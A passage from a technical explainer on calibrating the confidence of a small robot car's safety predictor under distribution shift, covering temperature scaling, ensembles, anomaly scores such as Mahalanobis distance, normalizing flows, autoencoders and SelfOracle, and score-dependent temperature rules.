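Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 dropout passes per photograph, but found diminishing returns beyond about five, for dropout and ensembles alike. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, used ten passes. For a robot, even five can be a lot. A camera that delivers 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each, so a network that needs 8 milliseconds could run five times in sequence but not ten, and the controller needs some of that time too. (Hardware that processes several copies in parallel relaxes the limit.)

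A version of dropout that randomises only the input to the last layer takes less compute, because the rest of the network runs only once. On corrupted ImageNet pictures its median ECE was 7.1%, about the same as with temperature scaling, but on CIFAR-10 it was 13.6%, slightly worse than the plain network.

Ovadia and colleagues did not evaluate test-time augmentation, so evidence of its effect on a safety predictor has to come from elsewhere, such as the DonkeyCar experiment. Augmentation also needs more care in safety prediction than in object recognition. Shifting a picture of a cat ten pixels to the left doesn't change the correct label, but a shifted view of the track looks like a view from a different position, where the correct probability of staying safe may be different.

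### Newer classifiers that start out underconfident

The networks in the 2019 benchmark are now old. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer) with three from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%. The Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8%. The newer networks were also underconfident, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had reported in 2017.

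Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on 97 shifted test sets. Of these, 95 contained synthetic corruptions, covering 19 types at five severities each. As severity increased, ECE rose for the three older networks and fell for the three newer ones. The other two contained natural photographs. On ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 new pictures collected by the original procedure, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, a much harder set, the older networks' calibration became far worse while the newer networks' stayed roughly stable. That comparison is unfair to ResNet-50, though, because ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

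In all six networks, the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. The older networks were already overconfident and became more so. The newer ones started out underconfident and moved closer to correct calibration, and the change was smaller. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift.

Temperature scaling can therefore make calibration worse under shift. On familiar photographs, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. But EVA's ECE was 1.8 points higher with it than without it at severity 4, and 3.4 points higher at severity 5. Three methods more flexible than temperature scaling also worsened EVA's calibration at those severities. ConvNeXt still benefited on ImageNet-V2, but not on ImageNet-A.

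A two-label example shows how the correction can worsen calibration under shift. Suppose a network is right on 86% of familiar images, always with confidence 0.77. The best temperature is then about 0.67, which raises the confidence to 0.86. Under a shift, the network's accuracy falls to 68% and its raw confidence to 0.70, only 2 points too high. Dividing the logits by 0.67 raises that confidence to 0.78, which is 10 points too high, because it removes the underconfidence that had largely offset the effect of the shift.

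Even so, the corrected newer networks had lower ECE than the corrected older ones under severe shift, and Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling. They did not establish why the newer networks are underconfident. Architecture alone does not explain why the newer networks' calibration stayed steady under shift, because it no longer did so after ConvNeXt and BEiT, already trained on ImageNet, were trained further on images of skin lesions. On corrupted versions of those images, ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture. Hekler and colleagues point to extensive pre-training on similar data, which is plausible, but the older Vision Transformer was also pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet, and it was overconfident. Differences in augmentation and regularisation may also matter.

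### Natural shifts, and unrelated pictures as a remedy

A method that works on synthetic corruptions such as blur may fail on images from a new hospital's scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that arise in practice, including wildlife photographs from new locations, mammograms from other machines and tissue slides from other hospitals. Some models, including small ones such as MobileNet and ResNet-18, started from random weights. Others started from foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of images.

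They first compared training methods that discourage high confidence. One was label smoothing, and another was entropy regularisation, which rewards outputs that spread probability over several labels:

$$L = -\ln p(y) - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and Roschewitz and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. For networks trained from random weights, combining the two gave the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks with natural photographs, its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. But once they applied a correction after training, no training method was consistently better than cross-entropy, which matches what Zhang and colleagues found for label smoothing on CIFAR-10.

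For single networks, the most effective correction was a simple one from Roschewitz and colleagues, who added photographs of textures unrelated to the task to the held-out images used to fit the temperature. The target for each texture gave every class equal probability. About one texture for every ten held-out images worked well in most cases, and adding textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. A correction based on distance from the training data had mixed effects.

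The textures work by raising the temperature. In the earlier example of the car, the best temperature was 1.77, which lowered a confidence of 0.98 to 0.90. If one texture image with a target of 0.5 is added for every ten frames, and the network is just as confident about the textures, the best temperature rises to about 2.1 and 0.98 becomes 0.86. In the dark, where 60% of the predictions are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 26. With the lights on, a new gap of 4 points appears. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found on several tasks that calibration improved under shift but worsened on familiar images.

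Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction they used. Fitting a temperature for each network and then averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while averaging first and then fitting one temperature often gave lower ECE on familiar images. This would be expected if averaging makes predictions slightly underconfident on familiar images, because a temperature fitted afterwards corrects that. Texture images often made ensembles worse, probably because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough.

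Based on these comparisons, they recommend starting from a foundation model if possible. If there is enough computing power for several networks, they recommend calibrating each with ordinary temperature scaling and averaging the results. If there is only one network, they recommend including a few unrelated images when fitting the temperature. They see no need for a special training loss if a correction will follow. The foundation models' advantage came from pre-training, not from their size. Among networks trained from random weights, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

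### Learning from unlabelled images of the new conditions

Engineers can sometimes collect unlabelled images from the place where a system will operate. The training method in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) needs these images as well as labelled ones from the original conditions. It also assumes covariate shift, which means that the probability of each label given an image stays the same.

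Even then, calibration can fail, and Dong and colleagues prove exactly when. Let $S$ be the network's output and $Y$ the true label. By the law of total probability,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y=1 \mid X) \mid S\bigr],$$

where the average runs over all images $X$ that receive the output $S$. Calibration carries over to the new conditions if and only if this average is the same there for every value of $S$. For example, a predictor might output 0.90 both for straights, where the car stays safe 95% of the time, and for gentle bends, where it stays safe 85% of the time. With equal numbers of each, 0.90 is correct. On a track where 80% of those frames show bends, the true rate is 87%. If the two kinds of frame were equally safe, the mix could change completely without affecting calibration.

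The training loss penalises differences between these averages. A second output layer, trained on the labelled images, estimates $P(Y \mid X)$. The method groups images by the network's confidence, compares the average estimate in each group between the old and new conditions, and adds the differences to the cross-entropy. The ECE in per cent under the new conditions, averaged over ten runs, was:

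| Network and shift | Cross-entropy only | Temperature scaling | Dong and colleagues' method | Calibration with labels from the new conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits to house numbers | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50, artwork, cartoons and sketches to photographs | 22.3 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| ViT-L, photographs to sketches | 55.8 | 53.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

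Temperature scaling fitted on the original images barely improved calibration here. Older methods for covariate shift give more weight to familiar images that resemble the new ones, but the weights become unstable when there are very few such images. On the house numbers, LeNet-5 had an ECE of 63.7% after one of these methods was applied, slightly worse than before. The same problem would arise for a car that has recorded only well-lit frames and then has to drive in the dark.

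Dong and colleagues' method avoids those weights, but its second output layer was trained only on labels from the original conditions, so its estimates for new images may be wrong too. ECE was still 21.5% on the house numbers, which shows that unlabelled images are a poor substitute for labelled ones when the shift is large. The method also requires retraining for each new set of conditions, and it assumes covariate shift, which rules out a steering bias.

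### Where the claim of overconfidence holds

The claim that modern neural networks are overconfident no longer holds in general for familiar images. It described the classifiers of 2017 well, but ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA are underconfident on ImageNet. The claim that a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy has held up better. Whether a particular network ends up overconfident depends on its calibration before the shift and on how severe the shift is. The risk is greatest for networks without broad pre-training and for pre-trained networks later specialised in a narrow task.

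A small safety predictor trained mostly on footage from one track probably belongs in that group, mainly because its training data is so narrow. Its size matters less, since both the tiny LeNet-5 and the very large ViT-L had an ECE above 50% in Dong and colleagues' hardest tests. The nearest comparison may be the medical networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, which had few classes, standardised views and in one case only 780 images, although those networks had the advantage of ImageNet pretraining.

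The size of the error is harder to predict. With two labels, guessing is right about half the time, so the gap between confidence and accuracy will seldom exceed 50 points, and figures like LeNet-5's 61.9% do not apply. The photograph benchmarks also test recognition of what is in a picture, whereas a safety predictor has to forecast what a controller will do next. The advertising test had two labels and a future outcome, and neither temperature scaling nor an ensemble reduced the median ECE in that test.

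A single temperature, perhaps fitted with some texture photographs, is the simplest of these corrections for a robot that can run only one pass per frame and has no images from the new conditions. The temperature applies the same correction to dark frames as to bright ones.

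## Anomaly scores for a camera stream

To correct a model's confidence more strongly on dark frames than on bright ones, a system needs a number that differs between them. Anomaly scores provide such a number. Most can be set up using only recordings of normal driving, which matters because nobody can collect examples of every fault in advance. A score may come from the model's output, its internal features, the pixels, the car's motion over several frames or the content of the scene, and each of these sources misses some anomalies.

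### Scores from the model's own output

The cheapest scores reuse probabilities that the model has already computed. Two common ones are

$$s_{\max} = 1 - \max_c p(c), \qquad H = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of label $c$. The first is one minus the maximum softmax probability. The second is the entropy, already familiar from entropy regularisation.

With two labels, both scores depend only on how far the logit is from zero, so they rank frames in the same order. The output of 0.98 in the dark room gives $s_{\max} = 0.02$ and $H = 0.10$, close to the minimum of zero, and a bright frame with the same output gets the same scores. A confidently wrong prediction always gets low scores, so they miss the errors that most need correcting. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give such errors as one reason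 safety-critical systems need separate monitors. Mao and colleagues report that, on the DonkeyCar, both scores were barely better than guessing at telling faulty conditions from normal driving.

A third score, the energy, uses the logits $z_c$ directly:

$$E = -\ln \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

The earlier logit pairs (1, −3) and (−9, −13) have the same softmax probabilities, but their energies are −1.02 and 8.98. Energy can't separate such cases for a predictor with a single logit $z$, which in effect fixes the other logit at zero. Its energy is $-\ln(1+e^z)$, so equal outputs again get equal scores. Energy also fails if an unfamiliar image produces very large logits, because the image then looks especially familiar.

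If several networks are available, their disagreement can serve as a score. For $K$ outputs $p_k$ with mean $\bar p$, the variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The five outputs in the earlier ensemble example (0.98, 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30) have a variance of 0.07. If all the networks made the same error and gave the same output, the variance would be zero.

### Distances between features

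A score can also compare the features inside the network with those of familiar images. The Mahalanobis distance does this with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the familiar features:

$$d_M(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

Take two invented features, the curvature of the track's left edge and that of its right edge. Both are in standard deviations from their average. The edges of a track bend together, so suppose the features have a correlation of 0.9. For feature values $a$ and $b$, the formula becomes

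$$d_M^2 = \frac{a^2+b^2-1.8\,ab}{0.19}.$$

| Frame | Left edge | Right edge | Straight-line distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp bend | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Edges bending in opposite directions | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second frame is closer to the mean, and neither of its values is unusual alone, but it gets the higher score because the two values rarely occur together.

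The formula treats the familiar data as a single oval cloud. If left bends and right bends form two separate clouds, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and a frame at that mean would score zero. The usual version for classifiers therefore fits one mean per class and uses the distance to the nearest one. When there are many features, some are nearly duplicates of others, which makes $\Sigma$ hard to invert, so engineers add a small number to its diagonal.

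Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the data. They store the features of the training images and use the distance to the $k$-th closest one, $f_{(k)}$:

$$d_k(f) = \lVert f - f_{(k)} \rVert.$$

Memory and search time grow with the training set. The 25 normal DonkeyCar recordings contain about 18,700 frames, so storing 512 features per frame would take only about 38 megabytes. But a fleet of cars would collect far more frames.

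Neither distance can detect a change that the features don't capture, such as a change in brightness when the predictor ignores brightness. Li and colleagues' network, which barely separated dogs from cats, had this problem.

### Several layers at once

Early layers may still contain information about brightness and texture that later layers discard, so some methods combine scores from many layers. An older detector computes a Mahalanobis distance at each layer and trains a small classifier to weight the distances. That classifier needs examples of anomalies, as Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*.

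Their own method, MACS, starts by compressing each layer's input. Let $A$ be the matrix of a layer's weights with its biases as an extra column. A singular value decomposition, $A = P\,S\,Q^{\top}$, orders the directions of the input $x$ by how strongly they affect the layer's output. Keeping the first few columns of $Q$, written $Q'$, gives a short code

$$v = Q'^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

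MACS then clusters these codes and links the clusters to labels, which gives a rough probability for each label at each layer. The final score measures how well this grid of probabilities matches the typical grid for the label the network predicted. Suppose three layers typically give "safe" probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 when the network predicts "safe". A dark frame with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.98 has a normal value in the last layer but an unusually low one in the middle layer.

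Capelli and colleagues report better results than the methods they compared against, using a fraction of the computation. They tested two image classifiers, VGG16 and ViT-B/16, neither of which forecasts safety.

Some evidence also suggests that internal features add little once a monitor makes good use of the output. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of nearby lanes from seven cameras. They counted a frame as a failure if the average error of the matched lanes exceeded half a metre, and measured how well different monitors ranked failures above other frames.

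| Information used | Learned from labelled failures? | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density of features from all cameras | No | 0.636 |
| Density of bird's-eye-view features | No | 0.729 |
| Camera and bird's-eye-view features | Yes | 0.780 |
| The lanes the network drew | Yes | 0.825 |
| The drawn lanes and both sets of features | Yes | 0.811 |

The difference between the last two rows is within statistical noise. In a second test, on a network that plans a car's path, internal features reached 0.868, while the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path together reached 0.924.

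This does not justify using the maximum softmax probability, because a safety predictor outputs one probability, whereas LaneSegNet outputs a set of lane shapes, which Advani and colleagues summarised in 167 numbers. The better monitors also learned from labelled failures, unlike the two density scores. Still, a multi-layer score should outperform a monitor of this kind to justify the extra computation.

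### Densities that favour simple images

A normalizing flow estimates how densely the training data fill the space around an input, which may be an image or a list of features. It is an invertible network that turns the input $x$ into a code $f(x)$ of the same size. Training adjusts the network so that the codes of the training data follow a simple bell-shaped distribution $p_z$. The log-density of an input is then

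$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_z(f(x)) + \ln\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term accounts for stretching. In one dimension, if $f(x) = 2x$, the flow moves points twice as far apart, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at its code. The anomaly score is $-\ln p(x)$, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have low density.

That assumption turned out to be wrong for images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained flows on one set of pictures and tested them on another. They reported bits per dimension, the negative log-density in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

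| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new pictures | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of one constant value | 0.59 |
| Clothing | Clothing, new pictures | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

A flow trained on animals and vehicles thus assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. The difference per pixel value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five flows did not solve it. The effect is not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

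A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this can happen, because a point can have high density without being typical of the samples. With 3,072 independent dimensions of variance 1, the density is highest at the exact centre, but samples almost never land near it because the region around it has so little volume. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 3,072 from the centre, so its log-density is about 1,536 lower than at the centre.

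Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar pattern in the image data. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance, and an approximate calculation for one type of flow predicts that lower variance raises the likelihood. When they pulled pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood rose. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes the failure as worst on images that are "simpler" than the training set. Fog reduces contrast, so these results suggest that it could make a flow score a car's camera frame as more familiar.

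One remedy is to treat an unusually high likelihood as just as suspicious as a low one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) developed such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* and found that it worked in several of the difficult cases. The test cannot separate two kinds of image whose likelihoods fall in the same range. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggests reducing the number of dimensions first and checking the flow against a plain bell-shaped distribution. Running the flow on a network's features is one way to reduce the dimensions, but the score then misses any anomaly those features don't capture.

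### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If its training images all show normal driving, it should rebuild normal frames well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$, over width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc})^2.$$

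This score doesn't depend on the safety predictor's features, so it can detect changes in brightness or blur that the predictor discards. But nothing in training forces an autoencoder to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, revisit a proof for the linear case. A linear autoencoder learns a few directions, the columns of a matrix $V$ with $V^{\top}V = I$, and reconstructs a row of pixel values $a$ as $aVV^{\top}$. Any input built from those directions has the form $a = cV^{\top}$, so

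$$aVV^{\top} = cV^{\top}VV^{\top} = cV^{\top} = a.$$

The reconstruction is perfect however large $c$ is. For example, if all the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (100, 100) has an error of zero, while the much closer point (1, −1) has an error of 1.

Simple images can also get a low reconstruction error, because an autoencoder that can reconstruct tiles, edges and shadows may easily reconstruct a plain grey surface. Low contrast also reduces the error directly. In a linear autoencoder without constant terms, dimming an image to a tenth of its brightness dims the reconstruction equally, so the squared error falls to a hundredth. Real autoencoders have constant terms and may output a bright track when the frame is dark, which produces a large error. This may be why reconstruction error detected darkness well on the DonkeyCar.

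For non-linear networks, Bouman and Heskes had to search for failures. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and found an artificial image, resembling none of the three, with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether such failures appeared depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes changed from one round of training to the next. A camera might never produce these artificial images, but a designer with only normal data has no reliable way to find out which real anomalies the autoencoder will miss.

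The opposite error happens too. Salehi and colleagues note that shifting a normal image by a single pixel can produce a high reconstruction loss.

### SelfOracle and its later tests

SelfOracle is an early driving monitor based on reconstruction error. Stocco and Calzana (2019), with Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella, presented it in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained autoencoders on 124,638 images of sunny driving in a simulator, then ran three driving networks on three tracks, in sunshine and in seven other conditions that combined rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm several seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

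To set the alarm threshold, they fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In their example the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the mean error is about 0.038. Errors exceed 0.056 in 5% of normal frames and 0.065 in 1%. The monitor compares the average error over recent frames with the threshold, so one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

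The best-performing autoencoder was a variational one, which learns a probability distribution over codes. Its results, counted over windows of about three seconds, were:

| | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False alarms in changed conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
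| Alarms in changed conditions that preceded a failure | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1%, which does not match these detailed results. DeepRoad, a competing method that measures distances to the nearest training images, predicted 33% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5.4% in normal conditions. Most of SelfOracle's alarms in bad weather or poor light did not precede a failure, because the car often coped with the unusual conditions.

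Performance barely fell when the alarm had to come up to six seconds before the failure. Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be due to the simulation, in which the weather and light changed gradually and warning signs were nearly always present. Performance also depended heavily on the threshold. A convolutional autoencoder ranked dangerous windows above normal ones with an AUROC of 0.86, but it predicted less than 4% of failures at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting.

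SelfOracle has since served as a baseline for other monitors, for example in *MarMot* (2023). The most informative retest comes from Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, two of whom had worked on the original. They compared it with the variance of the steering angles predicted by an ensemble or by repeated dropout passes. Besides bad weather, they tested deliberately faulty driving networks in normal sunshine. Their measure, $F_3$, combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of failures predicted), and gives recall much more weight:

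$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P R}{9P + R}.$$

| Method | Extreme weather and light | Moderate weather | Faulty driving network, sunshine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 |

SelfOracle still performed well in extreme conditions, where the images looked unusual. With a faulty network in sunshine, it predicted 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, probably because the view becomes unusual only once the car has begun to leave its lane. Each method used the threshold that worked best for it in these tests, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

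### Faults that single frames do not show

A steering bias or a processing delay can leave every frame looking normal, so a score for such faults has to compare frames and commands over time. One approach uses a world model, a network that compresses images into a small code and predicts how the code will change. If $z_t$ is the code of the current frame, $u_t$ the command and $F$ the prediction, the error is

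$$r_t = z_{t+1} - F(z_t, u_t).$$

Averaging this error over many frames, with its sign kept, can reveal a small persistent fault. Suppose a worn servo turns the car 0.1 degrees further per frame than predicted, and ordinary prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. The fault is too small to detect in one frame. If errors are independent, averaging over 25 frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.04 degrees, so the 0.1-degree bias is 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

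To detect a delay, the monitor shifts the record of steering commands by one frame, two frames and so on, and finds the shift at which the commands correlate best with the turning visible in the images. If the best shift is normally two frames and rises to six, the car is responding late. A frozen camera feed is simpler to detect, since consecutive frames are identical. The steering commands alone can show that a controller keeps overcorrecting, because it reverses the steering more often. Mao and colleagues combine a dozen measurements like these in one Mahalanobis distance.

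On a straight track, these scores have little steering to correlate with anything, so a delay may go unnoticed until the next bend. A new track layout can change the pattern of commands even when nothing is broken. Darkness can also disrupt the world model's predictions, so a high score does not prove that the steering is at fault.

Prediction over time is not always better than a single-frame score. One SelfOracle variant predicted each frame from the frames before it and had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.924 for the variational autoencoder. But those tests changed the weather and light and left the steering intact, so they did not include the kind of anomaly this variant is best suited to detect.

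### Odd scenes with ordinary pixels

An overturned truck, an example of semantic shift from Ferreira and colleagues, may be sharp, well lit and made of familiar textures. Reconstruction error could be low, and the car's motion is normal until it is too late. A vision-language model may help here. Such a model learns from captioned pictures to give an image and a fitting description similar codes. With $v$ the code of the image and $t$ the code of a description, one possible score is

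$$s = \max_{t \in \text{unfamiliar}} \cos(v,t) \;-\; \max_{t \in \text{familiar}} \cos(v,t),$$

where the cosine measures how closely two codes point in the same direction. If a frame scores 0.29 for "a person standing on the track" and 0.24 for "an empty track", then $s = 0.05$.

The score depends on the descriptions, so a hazard that nobody thought to list may match "an empty track" best. Turning the cosines into probabilities with softmax also brings back the problem of overconfidence. With a temperature of 0.01, the difference of 0.05 becomes a probability of 0.993 for the person, which would also need calibrating. A small frame of 64 by 64 pixels may not show enough detail to describe.

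Mao and colleagues propose adding a semantic score to their perception and dynamics scores, but they did not test one. It is unknown whether it would improve the confidence of a safety predictor.

### Scaling, averaging and computing cost

Raw scores have incompatible units. A reconstruction error might be 0.04 and a Mahalanobis distance 12. A common solution uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the raw score on familiar data:

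$$s = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{raw}}-\mu}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where clipping replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For the gamma curve in the SelfOracle example, $\mu$ is 0.038 and $\sigma$ about 0.010. An error of 0.048 becomes roughly 0.5, and anything above 0.058 becomes 1. About 3 to 4% of normal frames would reach that maximum. An error of 0.6 would get the same score as an error of 0.06, so the scaled score cannot distinguish a strange frame from an extremely strange one.

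The familiar data should not include the autoencoder's own training frames. An autoencoder often rebuilds those unusually well, which makes $\mu$ too low and ordinary new frames look anomalous. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so designers should set aside whole recordings instead of random frames.

Averaging over recent frames reduces the effect of glitches but delays the alarm. Suppose the score is averaged over ten frames, the alarm threshold is 0.5, and the scaled score jumps from 0 to 1 when the lights go out. A single bad frame raises the average only to 0.1, but if the lights stay out, the average reaches the threshold after five frames. At 12 frames a second that takes 0.42 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour, the top speed in the SelfOracle simulations, travels 5.6 metres.

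The extra computation depends on what the system already runs. Output scores need almost none, and a Mahalanobis distance adds a small matrix calculation. Reconstruction error needs a pass through a second network, unless the car already uses a world model that includes an autoencoder. On a desktop processor, Grewal and colleagues measured 12.8 milliseconds per image for SelfOracle, 2.5 for the ensemble of five and 17.7 for the ensemble of 50. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128. Even the slowest of these would fit into the earlier budget of 50 milliseconds per frame, with 3.1 milliseconds to spare, but the small computer on a DonkeyCar has much less processing power than that desktop machine.

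## How an anomaly score corrects a confidence

To use an anomaly score for calibration, an engineer needs a rule that takes the network's logit $z$ and the score $s$ and returns a corrected probability $q$. Most published rules keep the form of temperature scaling but let the temperature depend on the input:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T(s)}\right).$$

If the temperature $T$ rises with the anomaly score $s$, a dark frame and a bright frame with the same logit get different probabilities when their scores differ. Rules for setting $T(s)$ differ in the shape of the function and in the data used to choose its weights. The data seems to matter at least as much as the shape.

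### Two early rules

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, made the temperature a straight line in the score:

$$T(s) = T_0 + T_1 s.$$

They tested the rule on four recognition tasks in which the unfamiliar images still belonged to the trained classes. In one, a network learned to label faces as male or female from people aged 18 to 59, and the unfamiliar faces were younger or older. The uncorrected network's ECE was 1.3% on the familiar ages and 10.9% on the unfamiliar ones. The anomaly score came from ODIN, a detector based on the network's softmax output. They chose $T_0$ and $T_1$ by trying a grid of values on familiar validation images.

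When the rule was tuned on familiar images alone, $T_1$ usually came out as zero, which turns the rule back into ordinary temperature scaling. They then tuned it again on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, which they call cheating. On the face task this gave a loss of 0.297, compared with 0.328 for a single temperature and 0.313 for an ensemble of calibrated networks, all tuned on the same mix. The score contained useful information, but familiar images alone were not enough to determine its weight.

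Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, replaced the single score with nearest-neighbour distances from several layers of the network. Their method, Density-Aware Calibration (DAC), uses

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, d_l(x),$$

where $d_l(x)$ is the distance at layer $l$ from the image's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. The layer weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would raise confidence on outliers. DAC fits them on held-out familiar images, by minimising the squared difference between the softmax probabilities and the correct labels. It then passes the rescaled logits to a second calibrator, such as ordinary temperature scaling.

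The table gives the ECE in per cent for some of their networks, averaged over clean images and five severities of 18 corruptions.

| Network and training images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | DAC, then temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 30.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
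| BiT-M, ImageNet | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

DAC lowered the ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations of network and second calibrator that Tomani and colleagues tried. The size of the gain is hard to predict. It was 5 points for one network and almost nothing for another. These tests used synthetic corruptions, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that a distance-based correction had mixed effects on natural shifts.

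DAC works even when it is fitted without unfamiliar images, which is somewhat surprising because the rule from Li and Hoiem did not. One possible reason is that feature distances vary among familiar images too. An odd-looking cat is further from the other cats, and the network is more often wrong about it, so mistakes on familiar images provide some information about how to weight the distance. ODIN's score comes from the same output that the temperature already rescales, so it may add little. The fitted weights in DAC are consistent with this, since they concentrated on a few hidden layers and never on the logits.

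### Exponential, bounded and shrinkage rules

Mao and colleagues multiply a base temperature by an exponential:

$$T(s) = T_k\, e^{ws}, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

Here $T_k$ is an ordinary temperature for predictions $k$ steps ahead. With the two scores, perception $\rho$ and dynamics $\delta$, the exponent becomes $w_\rho\rho + w_\delta\delta$. The exponential keeps the temperature positive, and equal increases in a score multiply the temperature by equal factors. Because $w$ and $s$ are never negative, the correction can only lower confidence relative to using $T_k$ alone.

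The output of 0.98 from the dark room has a logit of 3.89. If $T_k = 1.5$ and $w = 1.2$, the temperature at $s = 0$ is 1.5 and the corrected probability is 0.93. At $s = 1$, the temperature rises to $1.5 \times e^{1.2} = 4.98$, which reduces the logit to 0.78 and the probability to 0.69.

(The DonkeyCar study also uses a simplified version of DAC as a baseline. It takes the distance $d$ from a single layer, scales it to lie between 0 and 1, and sets $T = T_k e^{2d}$. The weight of 2 is fixed in advance, so this baseline lacks the fitted layer weights of the original.)

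A bounded rule limits how far the score can move the temperature:

$$T(s) = T\,\bigl(1 + g\tanh(ws)\bigr).$$

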